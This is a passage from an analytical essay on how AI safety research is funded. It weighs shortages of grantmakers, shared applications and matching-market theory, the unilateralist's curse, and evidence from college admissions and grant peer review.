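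He also complained that AI safety funders don't score applications against published criteria. He had spent five years reviewing applications for public homelessness grants, where a rehousing programme might earn up to 8 points for providing the number of apartments it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Applicants there could see why they had lost, whereas an AI safety researcher who receives a two-line rejection can't tell whether the project was hopeless or nearly funded. A paper on deception in language models is harder to score than the number of apartments provided, as he partly conceded. He would let grantmakers overrule the score if they explained why.

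### Do good projects already find money?

When Nonlinear announced its shared application in 2023, one commenter reported hearing from big funders that everything in AI safety that should be funded already was, and that the real need was for good people. The head of EA Funds made a milder claim. He asked for examples of good projects that had gone unfunded in the past year, and thought that many of the projects funders passed over were either harmful or unlikely to achieve much. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote that a substantial fraction of the rejected applications she saw, though far from all, seemed likely to do harm. Having more funders would make it more likely that one of them backs such a project by mistake.

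Nonlinear replied that many people get only part of what they ask for, so even successful applicants could use more donors. An evaluator at EA Funds also disagreed with its head. He wrote that the bar had risen over the previous year, and that the fund was now refusing projects it would have supported before and that he was confident were worth doing. In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a fund manager described comparing applications with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If money becomes scarce, the breakeven grant gets better, so a project can fall below it without getting worse.

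Nonlinear's broader reply was that a single refusal is weak evidence about a project's quality. Even Y Combinator, a successful startup investor, misses good companies, and it at least finds out later which companies made money, while grantmakers in AI safety may never learn whether a project helped. Nonlinear also claimed that often only one person at a large funder reads an application, and that this person may be tired or unfamiliar with the topic. A grantmaker quoted by 80,000 Hours said he looked for the information that would let him reject a proposal fastest, so that he could concentrate on the best ones. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it will lead to some mistaken refusals.

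A grantmaker's refusal is still useful information for other donors. Suppose 30 of 100 projects are good, and a grantmaker funds 70% of the good ones and 20% of the others. She refuses 65 projects, 9 of which are good, so a refused project has about a 14% chance of being good, down from 30% before her decision. Another donor would have reason to be more sceptical of those 65 projects, but would be wrong to ignore them all. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for AI safety.

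If funders copy each other, an applicant may learn little more from several refusals than from one. An LTFF manager wrote in 2023 that other institutions seldom funded technical safety work that Open Philanthropy wasn't funding, and often followed its decisions. Another commenter had heard that funders commonly ask new projects why a bigger funder hasn't already paid for them. For a founder without connections this is circular, because each funder is waiting for another to fund the project first.

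Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, agreed that having too few grantmakers had held back its giving in that area. But he added that when the team had looked for good projects it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at how few excellent ones were ready to start. He is one of the more credible witnesses because he admitted a failure by his own employer while limiting the excuse for it. He didn't say how the team had searched, and an understaffed team might well miss people like our researcher.

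"Ready to start" is also an important qualification. Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote in 2023 that the people applying to work there could probably have staffed a handful of new organisations, but someone needed to found them. In 2026 Chen, who was launching an incubator for new projects at the time, still thought that organisations, people and good ideas would be scarce once money was plentiful. If both are right, a donor could see many capable people in the field and still find few projects to fund.

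In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, the donation adviser Zach argues that grantmakers should spend most of their time finding or creating excellent projects. He calculates that moving $1 million from a project that just meets the funder's bar to a new one ten times as good gains the equivalent of another $9 million spent at the bar. Moving it to a project 1.5 times as good gains the equivalent of only $500,000, so finding the tenfold project is 18 times as valuable. Zach warns that many of his points come from reasoning rather than experience, and the calculation leaves out how hard it is to find a tenfold project. If he is right, a grantmaker who works through a long queue of average applications is wasting time, and applicants in that queue have good reason to feel neglected.

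A reader had found that $5,000 or $10,000 for a paper or a small experiment could do as much good as a further $200,000 elsewhere, and asked Zach how to cope with the overheads. Zach answered that he isn't good at finding such projects, but that when one comes along that looks great and seems unlikely to do harm, funders should simply pay for it.

### Choosing the project separately from the person

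Sophie Kim's idea is to have some people propose projects and others lead them, which would address the shortages of both founders and assessors. If specialists worked out what the field is missing and designed the projects, a funder that already liked a plan would only need to judge whether an applicant could carry it out.

At the Institute for Progress, freelancers do this work. Besides full proposals, the institute accepts bare ideas and pays $1,000 for each one it publishes. It also helps authors turn their proposals into detailed plans and introduces them to funders. Atlas Computing, run by Evan Miyazono, wants to employ full-time "field strategists" to do the same kind of thinking. They would find problems that no existing organisation considers its own, define them, and make it easy for someone else to take over.

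Kim's proposal would help researchers who can run a project but can't spot gaps in the field, as well as those who can spot gaps but can't run a project. A funder could also assess one plan and then compare several people who might lead it, which should save time. One reader of the proposal had already applied to be a field strategist, after years of pitching ideas in the hope that someone else would take them up.

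But funders must still judge the people, which may be the hardest part of the assessment. They can read a plan in an afternoon, whereas judging a stranger requires references, interviews and some willingness to take a risk. The two judgements also overlap, because the same plan for interpretability research may be excellent for one team and hopeless for another. Founders may also abandon someone else's idea sooner than their own. Kim, who was developing a course for new grantmakers, offered the two organisations as examples of the approach but gave no results for either.

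### Which shortage fits the accounts

The accounts from 2023 and 2026 disagree partly because conditions changed. In 2023 Nonlinear wrote that funders had told it they wanted more applications, and that SFF and the LTFF often funded more than half of those they received. At those rates, encouraging more people to apply might well have produced more grants. Later that year an LTFF manager said the fund's two main constraints were money and strategic vision, and thought that assessors and good applications had constrained it more in the past. By 2026 the largest funder had plenty of money, and its former grantmaker described a queue that staff couldn't clear.

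For 2026, the evidence best fits a shortage of assessors whom funders trust. That evidence comes from people with an interest in reporting such a shortage, but Coefficient's closed call also suggests there is one. Poor awareness seems to be a real problem too, especially among people seeking small grants, and it matters most where a funder still has time to read more applications. Favaloro's search gives reason to doubt that solving either problem would uncover many excellent, fully formed projects.

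There appears to be no published survey, with a stated sample, of which funders AI safety applicants know, so how much awareness matters is still a guess. Nonlinear's figure of "one or two" is an impression from conversations and is now more than three years old.

A useful survey would need to reach people who never applied, so it could not rely on funders' mailing lists alone. It could draw one random sample from recent graduates of AI safety training programmes and another from applicants rejected by SFF, Manifund or the LTFF. Respondents would first name every funder they could think of, then tick the ones they recognised on a list that included one invented funder to catch people who tick everything. For each funder they recognised, they would say whether they believed it would accept an application like theirs and whether they had applied. Researchers could compare these beliefs with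 the funders' actual rules. Rejected applicants would also say what they did next. About 400 responses would put most percentages within five points of the true figure, if the people who answered resembled those who didn't.

The same survey could include an experiment. After answering, a randomly chosen half of respondents would receive a current list of funders suited to their kind of project. Six months later, everyone would report where they had applied and what funding they had received. If 20% of people without the list and 35% of people with it applied to a new funder, about 140 people in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. More applications without more grants would suggest a shortage of assessors, money or good projects. Telling these apart would require independent reviewers to read a sample of the rejected proposals without knowing the funders' decisions.

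## What economic theory predicts about shared applications

If applicants know only one or two funders, an obvious remedy is a *shared application*, which several funders can read and decide on separately. Economists have studied similar arrangements for students applying to universities and freelancers looking for work. Both sides of these markets bear search costs, the time and money they spend finding and vetting a partner.

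The economist Alvin Roth has helped redesign several such markets, including those for new doctors and kidney transplants. In *What have we learned from market design?* (2008), he argues that a market needs enough participants, which he calls thickness, and enough time for them to consider one another. A market with many participants and too little time is congested. Taking part should also be safe and simple, or people will make their deals elsewhere.

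American hospitals had trouble with both thickness and congestion. They competed for new doctors by making offers earlier and earlier, and by 1945 some were hiring almost two years before graduation. Medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a set date. This brought everyone into the market at the same time, but hospitals did not have time to work through their lists of candidates. If a hospital's first choice took time to consider an offer and then declined it, the next candidate had often taken another job, so hospitals began to demand immediate answers. They eventually adopted a clearinghouse, in which hospitals and students rank each other and a central procedure matches them.

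A shared application makes a market thicker, but it doesn't give funders any more time to read.

### One hundred applicants and ten funders

Suppose 100 applicants seek money from 10 funders, each with 50 hours to read applications. If each applicant knows only one funder, and the applicants are spread evenly, each funder receives ten applications and can spend five hours on each. If a shared application instead sends every proposal to every funder, each funder receives 100 applications and can spend only half an hour on each. Each proposal still gets five hours of attention in total, but divided among ten funders.

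Ten half-hour reviews of an application are probably worth less than one five-hour review. If it takes 20 minutes to understand the project, a single reviewer has 4 hours and 40 minutes left to check claims and call referees, while ten reviewers have only 10 minutes each and probably none of them will call anyone.

Sharing notes would help. Each funder could spend two hours on each of ten applications and write up what it found, which takes 20 hours. Reading the other funders' notes on the remaining 90, at five minutes each, takes another 7.5 hours. That leaves 22.5 hours, enough to spend 4.5 hours on each of the five most promising projects. Specialising would also help. If one funder understands interpretability and another understands policy, each proposal can go to a funder who knows the subject and can spend the full five hours on it, though the applicant then depends on one person's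 judgement again.

The gain is much larger if applicants start out unevenly spread among funders. If all 100 know only the same funder, it has half an hour for each application while the other nine funders have a total of 450 unused hours. Sharing the applications puts those hours to use. This example resembles the "LTFF or bust" situation that Nonlinear described in 2023, provided that the other funders had time to spare.

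### Ten chances instead of one

A single applicant has a better chance of getting a grant by applying to more funders. If each funder accepts 10% of applications, someone who applies to one has a 10% chance. Someone who applies to ten fails only if all ten refuse, so if the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one grant is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Applying to ten funders can't improve everyone's chances if the budget is fixed. Suppose there are ten funders, each with one grant to give and ten applications, so each accepts 10%. If all 100 applicants apply to every funder, each funder accepts only 1%, and an applicant's chance of getting at least one grant is 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%. That is about the same as before, because there are still only ten grants. An applicant who gets a 65% chance by applying to all ten while everyone else applies to one is mostly taking chances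 away from the others.

A shared application could improve the choice of projects even if funders still make only ten grants. Suppose 100 applicants are divided at random into ten equal groups, and each of ten funders picks the best project in its group. Some of the ten best projects will usually land in the same group, where only one can win, so on average about 6.7 of the ten get funded. Funders who could compare all 100, and judged them perfectly, would fund all ten. Sharing could therefore redirect up to a third of the grants to better projects, but funders who have half an hour per application will miss some of that gain.

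The 65% figure also assumes that the funders judge projects independently, which is optimistic. If all ten judge every project the same way, ten applications are no better than one, and the chance stays at 10%. If they share a single opinion half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is about 38%. If other AI safety funders often follow Open Philanthropy, as an LTFF manager reported, the real figure could be well below 65%.

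### When cheaper applications leave people worse off

*Managing congestion in matching markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021) models a market in which each person applies to as many places as seems worthwhile. Each application takes a little effort, and employers must spend effort screening each applicant they consider. Only some pairs suit each other. Applicants accept the first offer they get and leave, but employers can't see who has left, so they may waste time on people who are no longer available.

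When applicants outnumber employers, they send too many applications. Each extra one slightly improves the sender's chances and slightly worsens everyone else's. Let *r* be the number of applicants per employer, and let a match be worth 1. If applying cost nothing, each applicant could expect 1/*r* on average. In the model, unless screening is very expensive, applicants end up with at most

(1/*r*) × (1 − (*r* − 1) × ln(*r*/(*r* − 1))).

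With ten applicants for each grant, applicants gain at most about 5% of what they would gain if applying took no effort. If a grant is worth $30,000 to the person who receives it, the average applicant could have gained $3,000 but gains at most about $155, and the effort of applying uses up most of the difference. Making each application easier does not remove this limit, because people respond by sending more.

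A shared application avoids part of this problem because applicants write it only once. If a form takes $800 worth of time (an invented figure), ten separate forms from each of 100 applicants would take $800,000 worth of applicants' time, far more than the $300,000 in grants they were competing for. One shared form each would take $80,000 worth. But the funders would have no less to read, because each of the ten would still read all 100 applications, for a total of 1,000 readings.

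The model gives a different result when employers outnumber applicants and applying takes little effort. Most applicants find a match, but employers keep screening people who have already accepted another offer. In the basic version of the model, where all employers are alike, the effort of screening cancels out the whole benefit of hiring, and some employers give up looking. Something similar could happen in AI safety if many donors wanted the same few excellent projects. A donor might spend a week on our researcher's $30,000 proposal and then learn that someone else funded it last month.

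Grants differ from jobs because a researcher can take $15,000 from each of two funders but usually can't take two full-time jobs. Still, out-of-date information wastes time in both markets. Arnosti and colleagues cite Andrey Fradkin's finding that Airbnb hosts rejected or ignored 49% of enquiries, often because the listing was out of date. An initial rejection halved the probability that a guest would book anything. A shared application that shows how much money a project still needs could prevent some of this waste.

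A limit on applications can also help. If our 100 applicants could each choose three funders, each funder would receive 30 applications on average and have 100 minutes for each. In the model, whenever employers are wasting time on applicants who are no longer available, some limit makes both sides better off. Charging for applications, or making the form longer, helps employers as much as a limit would but never helps applicants. This counts against the idea that a difficult form helps applicants by reducing competition, though such a form might also collect useful information, which would change the result. *Application Costs and Congestion in Matching Markets* (2017) found in an experiment that a low application cost reduced congestion without harming match quality.

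Weinberg and Zou (2016), in *Signal to noise in matching markets*, identify another reason easy applications can hurt both applicants and funders. An applicant who spends two days on a form for one funder has probably read its guidelines and thinks the project fits, but a funder can't infer this when an applicant ticks a box marked "send to all". Letting applicants mark one or two preferred funders, but not all of them, could restore some of that signal.

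Funders could also make the first move. Kanoria and Saban modelled searches in which people must spend effort to learn how much they value each potential partner. They conclude that when one side is much smaller, the platform should make that side initiate contact. With ten funders and 100 applicants, the funders would look through short summaries and write to the people who interested them. Our researcher would write less and receive fewer refusals, but might wait a long time and never hear from a funder.

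### More chances for harmful projects

An applicant with a harmful project also gets ten chances at funding. In AI safety, such a project might speed up dangerous capabilities, or lobby so clumsily that it turns officials against the field. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the project worth funding. If ten funders decide independently, the chance that at least one will back it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

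*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this as a general problem for groups in which any member can act alone. Even if all the members are careful and well-meaning, the most optimistic one makes the decision. One example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

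The 40% figure depends on funders having money to spare. If each funder receives ten times as many applications but makes no more grants, harmful projects also face stiffer competition, and the 5% should fall. The curse is therefore more worrying when a field has plenty of money but few people to assess projects, as seems to be the case in AI safety in 2026.

Funders could pool what they know before deciding. If one has called a referee and heard about a serious problem, the other nine can avoid funding the project. But discussion takes time and makes their judgements less independent, so it removes some of what made a shared application attractive, the chance that one funder will back a project another has rejected. In the example where funders share one opinion half the time, the chance that a harmful project gets money falls from 40% to about 23%, and the good project's chance falls from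 65% to 38%.

Giving every funder a veto would stop more harmful projects, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that it creates the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic funder then decides. If each of ten funders has a 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a good project, they will block about 40% of good projects. At 30%, they will block 97%. Vetoes would do less damage if funders could use them only for specific concerns about harm and had to explain their reasons to the others.

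A milder rule requires two supporters. The harmful project's chance of funding drops from 40% to about 9%, while a good project with a 10% chance at each funder drops from 65% to 26%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do.

Funders who can't talk to each other can be more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues assume in one version of their model that the true values of projects, and each person's errors in estimating them, follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone should act whenever the estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. To follow this rule precisely, funders would need to know how many others have seen the proposal, which a platform could easily tell them.

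Caution also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their principle. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also accept that telling people to conform more could make matters worse if those people already hesitate to act alone, as AI safety funders who copy the largest one may well do.

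### What a refusal tells the next donor

Donors who use a shared application will see many projects that other funders have already turned down, so they need to account for adverse selection. In the invented example from the previous section, 30% of all projects were good, but only 14% of those the grantmaker turned down were.

In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), an LTFF manager described refusals that an outside donor would have found hard to understand. Most came from the manager's own experience, but the manager disguised the details and sometimes merged several cases.

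One academic proposed what sounded like a promising new line of safety research. None of the fund's managers knew the subject, so they asked a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the work was already common there. Another application had endorsements from people in the community, but after reading it closely the managers couldn't tell how it differed from ordinary research on making AI systems more capable. A third applicant had produced no results from an earlier research grant from the fund and had not explained why.

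Some refusals involved concerns about people's conduct that a donor who read only the proposals would have missed. The managers looked into rumours and found problems such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. In another case, a different grantmaker warned them of serious doubts about a project leader's professional competence in a sensitive field.

Several donors also told an LTFF manager that they had paid for a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project. A shared record of decisions would help donors avoid such wrong guesses about other funders' opinions.

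The post gave other reasons for keeping such notes private. The notes might include confidential information, and public criticism could discourage good people from applying or start a cascade in which everybody adopts one funder's subjective opinion.

But a donor who assumes every refusal was well informed will make mistakes too. A project may lack money because nobody read the proposal, a funder misjudged it, or it fell outside that funder's interests. The manager also gave an example of excessive caution. One applicant's history had raised minor concerns, and another grantmaker funded the project before the manager could investigate, apparently without the same checks. The manager later followed up and was reasonably sure none of the worries had come true.

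Suppose the invented grantmaker has time to read only half of the 100 projects, chosen at random. She funds 17 or 18 of the 50 she reads, and about 14% of those she rejects are good. Of the 50 she never reads, 30% are still good. A donor who can't tell the rejected projects from the unread ones sees a pool in which about 24% are good, and will underrate the unread projects and overrate the rejected ones. The donor could correct for most of this by knowing which projects someone had assessed, and funders could share that without revealing their reasons.

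If a second, equally accurate grantmaker independently turns down the same project, the chance that it is good falls from 14% to about 6%. If she refuses only because the first one did, the chance stays at 14%, but a donor who sees both refusals may mistake them for independent judgements.

The post is good evidence that some refusals rest on facts a donor can't see, but not of how often this happens. The manager chose the examples partly because they involved possible harm or were interesting. According to the post, the most common reason for refusal was that the expected results did not justify the cost. A project refused for that reason could still suit a donor with different priorities.

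A commenter on Manifund's side questioned whether so much caution was worthwhile. The commenter imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them gains 600 units, before counting the cost of the grants. If instead two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding all of them loses 1,000 units. The commenter believed that the best projects do more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unpromising at the start. Another participant worried that the harm from a bad AI safety project could be much larger than a startup investor's loss, which is limited to the money invested. Neither offered data on how AI safety projects had turned out.

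### Two donors who like the same project

Showing a proposal to two willing donors doesn't guarantee that either will pay. Suppose two donors have $30,000 each, and both like our researcher's project best but have different second choices. Each would get 10 units of satisfaction if the researcher were funded, 8 if their own second choice were funded, and 3 if the other donor's second choice were funded.

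Alice and Bob both like the researcher's project best. If Alice funds it and Bob funds his second choice, Bob gets 18 units and Alice gets 13, so Alice would prefer to swap places. *Philanthropic coordination* describes the outcome in which each donor counts on the other to fund the shared favourite. Both then fund their second choices, each gets only 11 units, and the researcher gets nothing.

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) adds that Alice and Bob have reason to hide their plans. If Bob learns that Alice intends to fill the gap, he can keep his money for something else. GiveWell's ideal was for donors to be honest with each other and split the cost equally, so that neither would lose by speaking first. One reader objected that if Alice and Bob trusted each other's judgement, they might do better to fund the shared favourite and then look together for the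 next best project.

GiveWell faced this problem when a donor told it of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use at most $6.3 million well, while the donor preferred a maximum of $8.3 million. If GiveWell had subtracted the donor's gift from its own target, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, the same total as without the gift. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the year, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those two totals, partly so that donors would keep sharing their plans. It also had Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announce its grants before the main giving season, so that other donors could not hold back to see whether Good Ventures would fill a gap.

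Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, studied who volunteers for a job that everybody wants somebody else to do. In their model, if people know each other's costs and benefits and there is a time after which the job is no longer worth doing, then, other things being equal, whoever gains most relative to the cost volunteers at once. They contrast this with earlier work by Bliss and Nalebuff, in which people know only their own costs and those with higher costs wait longer, so the job may go undone for a while.

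This suggests that setting a deadline and having donors share some of their plans could shorten our researcher's wait. It also suggests that small donors will often rely on the largest funder to pay, since it can do so most easily. Similarly, once a platform lets funders read each other's assessment notes, each has a reason to wait for another to write them.

### Predictions to check

The models leave out a lot, including friendships, reputations and the chance that a rejected applicant will improve the project. But they can help in deciding what to look for in the records of schemes tried in AI safety.

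- A shared application should increase the number of good grants mainly when it reaches funders with unused money and time. If the participating funders already have long queues, applications should rise much faster than grants, and many proposals should get little or no attention. A scheme that greatly increased good grants from funders with full queues, without saving them any work, would count against this prediction.
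- Early users should do better than later ones. If the number of grants stays fixed while more people join, the success rate should fall, even if the quality of projects stays the same.
- Funders should read more of the applications they receive when the scheme limits how many each gets, directs proposals to suitable readers, or provides trustworthy notes. Showing which projects already have enough money should save further time. Simply making the form easier should not have these effects.
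- Schemes that let any one funder act alone should support more unusual projects and also more that other funders consider harmful. Vetoes should reduce both. To see which arrangement worked better, someone would have to examine what the projects achieved, including projects that only one funder wanted.
- Projects that funders assessed and refused should do worse, on average, than new ones when another donor pays for them. Projects that nobody had time to read should not show the same difference.
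- When several donors like a project, it should sometimes wait longer for money than a project with one committed donor. A deadline or an agreed rule for splitting the cost should shorten that delay. Dates of first interest and final payment would be enough to test this, if the platforms kept them.

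## Experiments and records from outside AI safety

American college admissions come closest to a large-scale test of a shared application. The Common Application, a single form that many colleges accept, began in 1975 with 15 liberal arts colleges and had about 700 members by 2016. By 2018, around a million students a year were using it to send about four million applications. Those figures show that the form is popular, but many of the students would have applied to the same colleges without it.

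### One form for many colleges

Knight and Schiff (2022), in *Reducing Frictions in College Admissions*, measured the form's effects by following about 1,600 colleges from 1990 to 2016 and comparing each one before and after it joined. Because colleges that join may differ from colleges that never do, they also ran a stricter test that compared each new member with colleges that would join three to five years later.

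| Change after joining | Compared with all colleges | Compared with future members |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | +12% | +11% |
| Yield (share of admitted students who enrol) | −9% | −7% |
| Students admitted | +11% | +8% |
| Acceptance rate | No clear change | −3% |
| Students from other states | +1.4 points | +0.6 points |
| Non-white students | +0.8 points | +1.9 points |
| Students with Pell Grants (federal aid for low incomes) | −2.4 points | −1.0 point |

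Yield falls because a student who applies to five colleges instead of three can still attend only one. At the average yield of 41%, a college with 400 places needed to make about 980 offers before joining. Afterwards it needed to make about 1,070. Making 90 more offers is a small burden for a college, but an AI safety funder who assesses a project that someone else has already funded wastes the whole assessment.

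The form also had more effect as more colleges accepted it. Joining raised a college's applications by about 8.5% when there were 100 members and by more than 16% when there were 700. A shared application for AI safety would have at most a dozen or so funders, though these might be most of the funders our researcher could apply to.

The fall in low-income students is a warning that a simpler form may not help outsiders. Knight and Schiff suggest that the shared form saves time but doesn't remove application fees, so the students it helps most are those who could already afford the fees. Grant applications are normally free, so this problem shouldn't arise in AI safety. But even with a shared form, some applicants would still lack referees or not know what funders want.

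Colleges may have joined as part of a wider plan to attract students, which would make the form's effect look larger than it was. Enrolment in the full sample grew by 3.7% after colleges joined, which is some sign of this. An earlier study by Liu, Ehrenberg and Mrdjenovic, covering 1975 to 2005, found a 6% rise in applications, about half the rise in the later study, and a 3% fall in yield. Research for Action's (2026) review of admissions reforms relies on these two studies, so its agreement with them adds little evidence.

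Neither result shows whether students attended colleges that suited them better. In the simplest version of Knight and Schiff's model, students are worse off, because making a second application easier lowers everyone's chance of admission. That model leaves out students who learn about a college through the form, or who would not have applied anywhere without it. Nobody could repeat this study in AI safety, because a 12% change across thirteen funders would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

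### Telling people where to apply

Telling people where they can apply is a cheaper remedy than a shared form. American researchers have tried this with students, with mixed results. Among the experiments that Knight and Schiff summarise, Hoxby and Turner gave able students from poorer families information about colleges and financial aid, and more of them applied to and attended selective colleges. Gurantz and colleagues tried something similar with low- and middle-income students and found little change in which colleges they attended. Bird and colleagues sent information about financial aid through the Common Application, and attendance did not rise.

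One university encouraged students to apply and promised four years of free tuition and fees to anyone it admitted. The share of students who applied rose from 26% to 68%, and the share who enrolled rose from 12% to 27%, according to results by Dynarski and colleagues that Research for Action reports. Many people who would have been admitted had not been applying.

A directory of AI safety funders resembles the weaker experiments because it tells people that funders exist but not whether applying is worthwhile. A funder can't promise our researcher a grant, but it could say in advance that it pays for six months of work by people without an employer, up to $50,000, and that it has money left this year. The university's results suggest that these details would attract more new applicants than a longer list of funders would, though a funder with a full queue may not want more applications.

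### A limited number of signals

Economists have also tested whether it helps to let applicants mark a few preferred recipients. The best experiment took place on a South Korean dating site.

For *Propose with a rose?*, Lee and Niederle (2014) worked with a dating company that ran two online events in 2008, with 613 participants. Each person could ask up to ten others for a date and attach a "virtual rose" to some of the requests. Most people had two roses, but a randomly chosen 20% had eight. Recipients could see which requests came with a rose, but not how many roses the sender had started with.

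Participants accepted 295 of 1,921 requests, or about 15%. After adjusting for how desirable the sender was and how choosy the recipient was, a rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. People may have sent roses where they already expected a yes, so Lee and Niederle made a second estimate using only the randomly assigned number of roses. That estimate was 4.1 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The comparison between the two groups is more convincing. Women with eight roses had 0.70 requests accepted on average, compared with 0.38 for women with two.

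The most desirable recipients ignored roses, presumably because they already assumed people were keen to meet them. Recipients in the middle group were 7.8 points more likely to accept a request with a rose. A rose was especially helpful when the sender was more desirable than the recipient, who might otherwise have assumed the sender wasn't serious.

Coefficient is probably like the most desirable recipients, since it already knows that applicants want its money. Signals could matter more to a donor with $30,000 who sees an excellent proposal and assumes that a large funder will pay for it. If each applicant could tell only two funders that their support was especially important, a donor who was told this would have reason to reconsider. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can accept money from several funders, so they have less reason to prefer one. The experiment also doesn't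 show how signals would work if everyone had many of them. A rose means little from someone who can attach one to eight of their ten requests, but only a fifth of participants could do that.

Many participants also used their roses badly. 32% of men and 69% of women sent requests without a rose while they still had roses left, and about 30% of all roses went to the top group, where they had no effect.

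Economists looking for university jobs have had a similar scheme since 2006. Departments get more good applicants than they can interview, and may pass over a strong candidate who seems likely to go elsewhere. The American Economic Association therefore lets each candidate signal interest to two employers, and advises them to choose places that would interview them only if they sent a signal. The evidence that this works is weak. As Lee and Niederle explain, Coles and colleagues found that candidates got more interviews where they had sent signals, but the data came from a small number of volunteers, and the researchers didn't know where else those candidates had applied. Only 66% of respondents in 2008 had used the scheme. Candidates from universities ranked 151st to 480th sent a quarter of their signals to the top 50, which were very likely to ignore them.

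An AI safety platform that offered signals would therefore need to explain them well and check whether they led funders to choose better projects. Neither of these schemes can show that. Lee and Niederle counted first dates, which don't show whether the couples would have good marriages.

### Would a second funder agree?

For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The researchers found no agreement among the reviewers, and concluded that an application's result depended more on who read it than on the research it proposed.

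Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together but did not make different panels agree. Slides from the same project, Carnes and Pier (2017), *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. One cause may be that reviewers score differently. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a researcher on the project saying that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

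These results exaggerate how much funders would disagree about an ordinary pile of applications. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had funded all the proposals, some at once and others after revision. Reviewers were therefore trying to tell good proposals from excellent ones, which is much harder than picking out hopeless ones. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes the same problem in other research. Seven earlier studies had found reliabilities between 0 and 0.5, but several had used only the best applications, and data from the full range gave about 0.6.

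The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), also found moderate agreement. It analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, and found average reliabilities from 0.50 to 0.65 for several reviewers together. For a single reviewer, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists several results of around 0.2, though one study found 0.80. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that if reliability is as low as earlier studies report, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach the usual standard of good reliability. That many reviewers would be impractical for a $30,000 grant.

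By a rough calculation, it makes sense for a researcher whose application has been refused to try another funder. The calculation assumes that each funder accepts the best fifth of the applications it reads and that scores follow a normal distribution. If two readers' scores have a correlation of 0.2, an application that one has refused has about an 18% chance with the other, compared with 20% for one that nobody has read, so the refusal is very weak evidence about the project. If each funder instead uses a panel, and the correlation is 0.6, the chance after a refusal is about 13%.

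Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap is expected by chance, since two people who each reject 80% of applications at random will also agree on most rejections. But later results also suggest that scores distinguish poorly between most strong applications. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. A reanalysis found that this came almost entirely from the top 2% of scores. Among grants scored in the top 20%, near the usual cut-off for funding, scores predicted success barely better than chance.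 Reviewers can apparently recognise a few outstanding proposals and many weak ones, while much of the middle depends on luck.

Bringing in specialists may not make reviewers agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who consistently differed from the others, so replacing a few eccentric grantmakers wouldn't reduce disagreement much either.

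These reviewers all judged written proposals, whereas the LTFF sometimes refused applicants because of faked data or a warning from a colleague. A second funder who learned the same facts would probably refuse too. AI safety funders also copy one another, so they may agree more than NIH reviewers do without being any more accurate. The field has no measure like citations to show who was right. But it would be easy to measure how much its grantmakers agree by having two of them score the same hundred proposals before they talk to each other.

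### What applying costs

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council received 3,727 proposals for its main grants in 2012 and funded 21% of those it reviewed. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed applicants just after the deadline, before anyone knew the results. Each proposal took an average of 34 working days to prepare. All the proposals together took about 550 years of work, worth AU$66 million in salaries, which is equal to 14% of the council's total funding budget. Applicants as a group spent about 170 working days for each proposal that was funded.

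Extra effort did not seem to help. Applicants who spent ten more days on a proposal were slightly less likely to succeed, although the difference could be due to chance. When researchers submitted several proposals and only some won, the ones they had ranked higher did no better. Proposals were 80 to 120 pages long, and nine of those pages held the main scientific case.

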